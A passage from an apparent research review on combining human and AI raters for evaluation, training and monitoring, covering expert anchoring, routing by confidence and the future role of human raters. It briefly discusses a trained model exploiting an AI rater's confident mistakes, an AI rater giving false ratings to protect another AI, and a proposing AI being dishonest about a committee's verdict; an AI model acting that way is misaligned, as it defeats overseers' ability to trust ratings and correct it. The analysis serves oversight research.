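Dividing up a task can also produce smaller questions that miss its purpose. In the May study, the task was to decide whether the assistant in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, but the AI broke it into smaller questions about gardening. Combining the answers to smaller questions gave the wrong answer on all 17 doubtful deception items in the test.

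*EduPanel* (July 2026) found less copying among its 12 experts, who scored each teaching video before seeing the AI's scores. They then rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5, and gave a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct score 77% of the time. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the researchers had planted an error, and 17% where the AI was correct.

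Leaving a rating unchanged can be the right response to a faulty AI score, since the expert's own score may be better. The experts' doubts were useful, but a system that saved only final scores would have lost those doubts. Experts can also miss good advice. All 12 had accepted a video's claim that DNA is copied during the first phase of meiosis, which the AI correctly flagged as an error. For scores without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale after they saw the AI's comments. No group rated the videos twice without seeing the AI's comments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a second look.

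### What would training, evaluation and monitoring gain?

None of these studies used its combined ratings to train a model or monitor a deployed one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Most claims about how combined ratings would help training, evaluation or monitoring are therefore inferred from accuracy on fixed sets of items.

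Training needs many ratings. At the DeepMind study's rates, people would have to rate about 146,000 items in a training run with a million ratings. At 5.5 ratings per item and 25 ratings an hour, this would take about 32,000 hours. A more practical plan is to use people's ratings to improve a reward model. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labels a set of preferences, people correct selected ones, and the developer retrains a reward model in rounds.

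Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, predict how good a reward model each mix of human and AI labels would produce, and use those predictions to choose which comparisons to send to people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that their experiments covered reward models and picking the best of several responses, but not reinforcement learning. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send difficult comparisons to a stronger AI rater rather than to people.

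Training also needs a rater that is hard to exploit. Jain and colleagues suggest that a mixed team might be harder to fool, because a trick that works on the AI may not work on people. Nobody has tested this by training a model against such a team. If people see only the items the AI rater is unsure about, the model could still exploit the AI's confident mistakes. For example, if the AI rater confidently accepts every sentence with a citation, people never see the invented citations.

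If people checked a random 5% of the confident ratings, they would discover the trick, but the trick would still work 95% of the time, which is often enough for a model to learn it. The sample would therefore be useful mainly as an audit.

The benefit is closest to being demonstrated for evaluation, since the DeepMind study produced more accurate ratings of a fixed set of sentences. Using such ratings as a calibration set is a further step, because the set has to include a random sample of all items. More than half of the AI's mistakes in that study were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, and an evaluator who sent people only the sentences below it would learn nothing about those mistakes.

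Labellers shouldn't see the AI's verdicts, because copying its mistakes would make it look more accurate than it is. If they copied half of the mistakes made by the rater in the running example and were otherwise perfect, then on equal numbers of true and false sentences, both of its error rates would appear to be 5% instead of 10%, and J would appear to be 0.9 instead of 0.8. Showing labellers only the AI's evidence should be safer, though they could still repeat its mistakes where it missed evidence. Reference labels are scarce, so making a small set this carefully is probably the best use of skilled raters' time.

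The evidence is least encouraging for monitoring, which depends on sending the right cases to people because reviewers can read only a few. In the May study, confidence did not help find the AI's mistakes about deception. In the October study, people missed 10.3% of unsafe plans without assistance, 18.8% with the list of answers and 15.1% with the divided task. Assistance also led them to make fewer mistakes about safe plans, which would reduce false alarms. Whether the assistance is worth using depends on how rare unsafe plans are and how much harm a missed one does.

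A developer could instead choose which cases people review by what is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every action an agent takes, and recommends that they make decisions at set points, depending on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. An agent might need approval to delete a database but not to read one, however confident the monitor is. This avoids relying on the AI's confidence to identify its errors, but it doesn't help the reviewer judge the case correctly.

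### Will human raters still be needed?

If AI raters keep improving, the items on which people do better may become too few to matter. But Jain and colleagues give several reasons to expect a lasting role for people. One is that AI abilities are uneven, so an AI rater that is better on average may still fail on cases that people find easy. The May study found some signs of this. People were better at noticing social manipulation and familiar patterns of fraud, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats.

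Another reason to include people is that an AI rater might deliberately give false ratings, for example to protect another AI system. People can do this too, but societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions and of limiting the damage when that trust is misplaced. A person who is less accurate than the AI could still be worth including if their mistakes have a different cause from the AI's.

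There may also be a legal reason. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, but this ability is of little use if they accept whatever the system recommends. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU has postponed these obligations for one large group of systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

The most disputed reason concerns values. Jain and colleagues argue that people, by definition, judge human preferences more accurately than AI does, and that an AI is unlikely to know what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

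One objection is that people aren't consistent enough for "accurate" to mean much. Their answers change with the wording of a question, what they have recently read and how long they think. More careful deliberation may not solve this, because relying on it means choosing which of a person's conflicting judgments should count. On this view, researchers should look for an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement, instead of trying to make raters more accurate.

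A stronger form of the objection is that a committee's verdict on an AI's proposal is predictable, at least in principle. A sufficiently capable AI could predict the verdict and act on it without the committee meeting. This might even be safer, because a real committee can be manipulated.

Defenders of human raters can accept that snap judgments are unreliable. They may want people from different backgrounds to deliberate over a set of questions, have an AI turn their answers into proposed rules, and then have the same people criticise those rules. The AI could also point out contradictions in their answers. People would still be the source of information about what they value, even if an AI did most of the writing.

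Developers who use AI to predict a committee's decisions also need real committees to check the predictions against, particularly on new kinds of question. If the AI making the predictions is also the one whose proposal is under review, it may be wrong or dishonest about both the proposal and the committee's likely decision. Good predictions could greatly reduce how often people need to meet, leaving human raters the smaller job of supplying and updating the reference labels.

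Jain and colleagues expect a similar change. Even if AI raters supply all the ratings in training, people could still train those raters, test them and write the rules they follow.

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study and led the two later ones, has since left the company to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit in London. It began in 2026 with an $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $4 million is pledged for after the first year. It plans to spend its first six months mainly on building better raters from people and AI together. It then intends to study how AI companies could use them in training, evaluation and monitoring, perhaps after trials with outside evaluators. Later work would cover the instructions that raters follow.

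The October study, led by Sampura researchers, suggests two ideas to try first: showing people evidence without a verdict, and asking for their judgement before they see any advice. Shi and colleagues want both tested on answers that the AI is confident about but gets wrong, which confidence-based hybridization would never send to a person.
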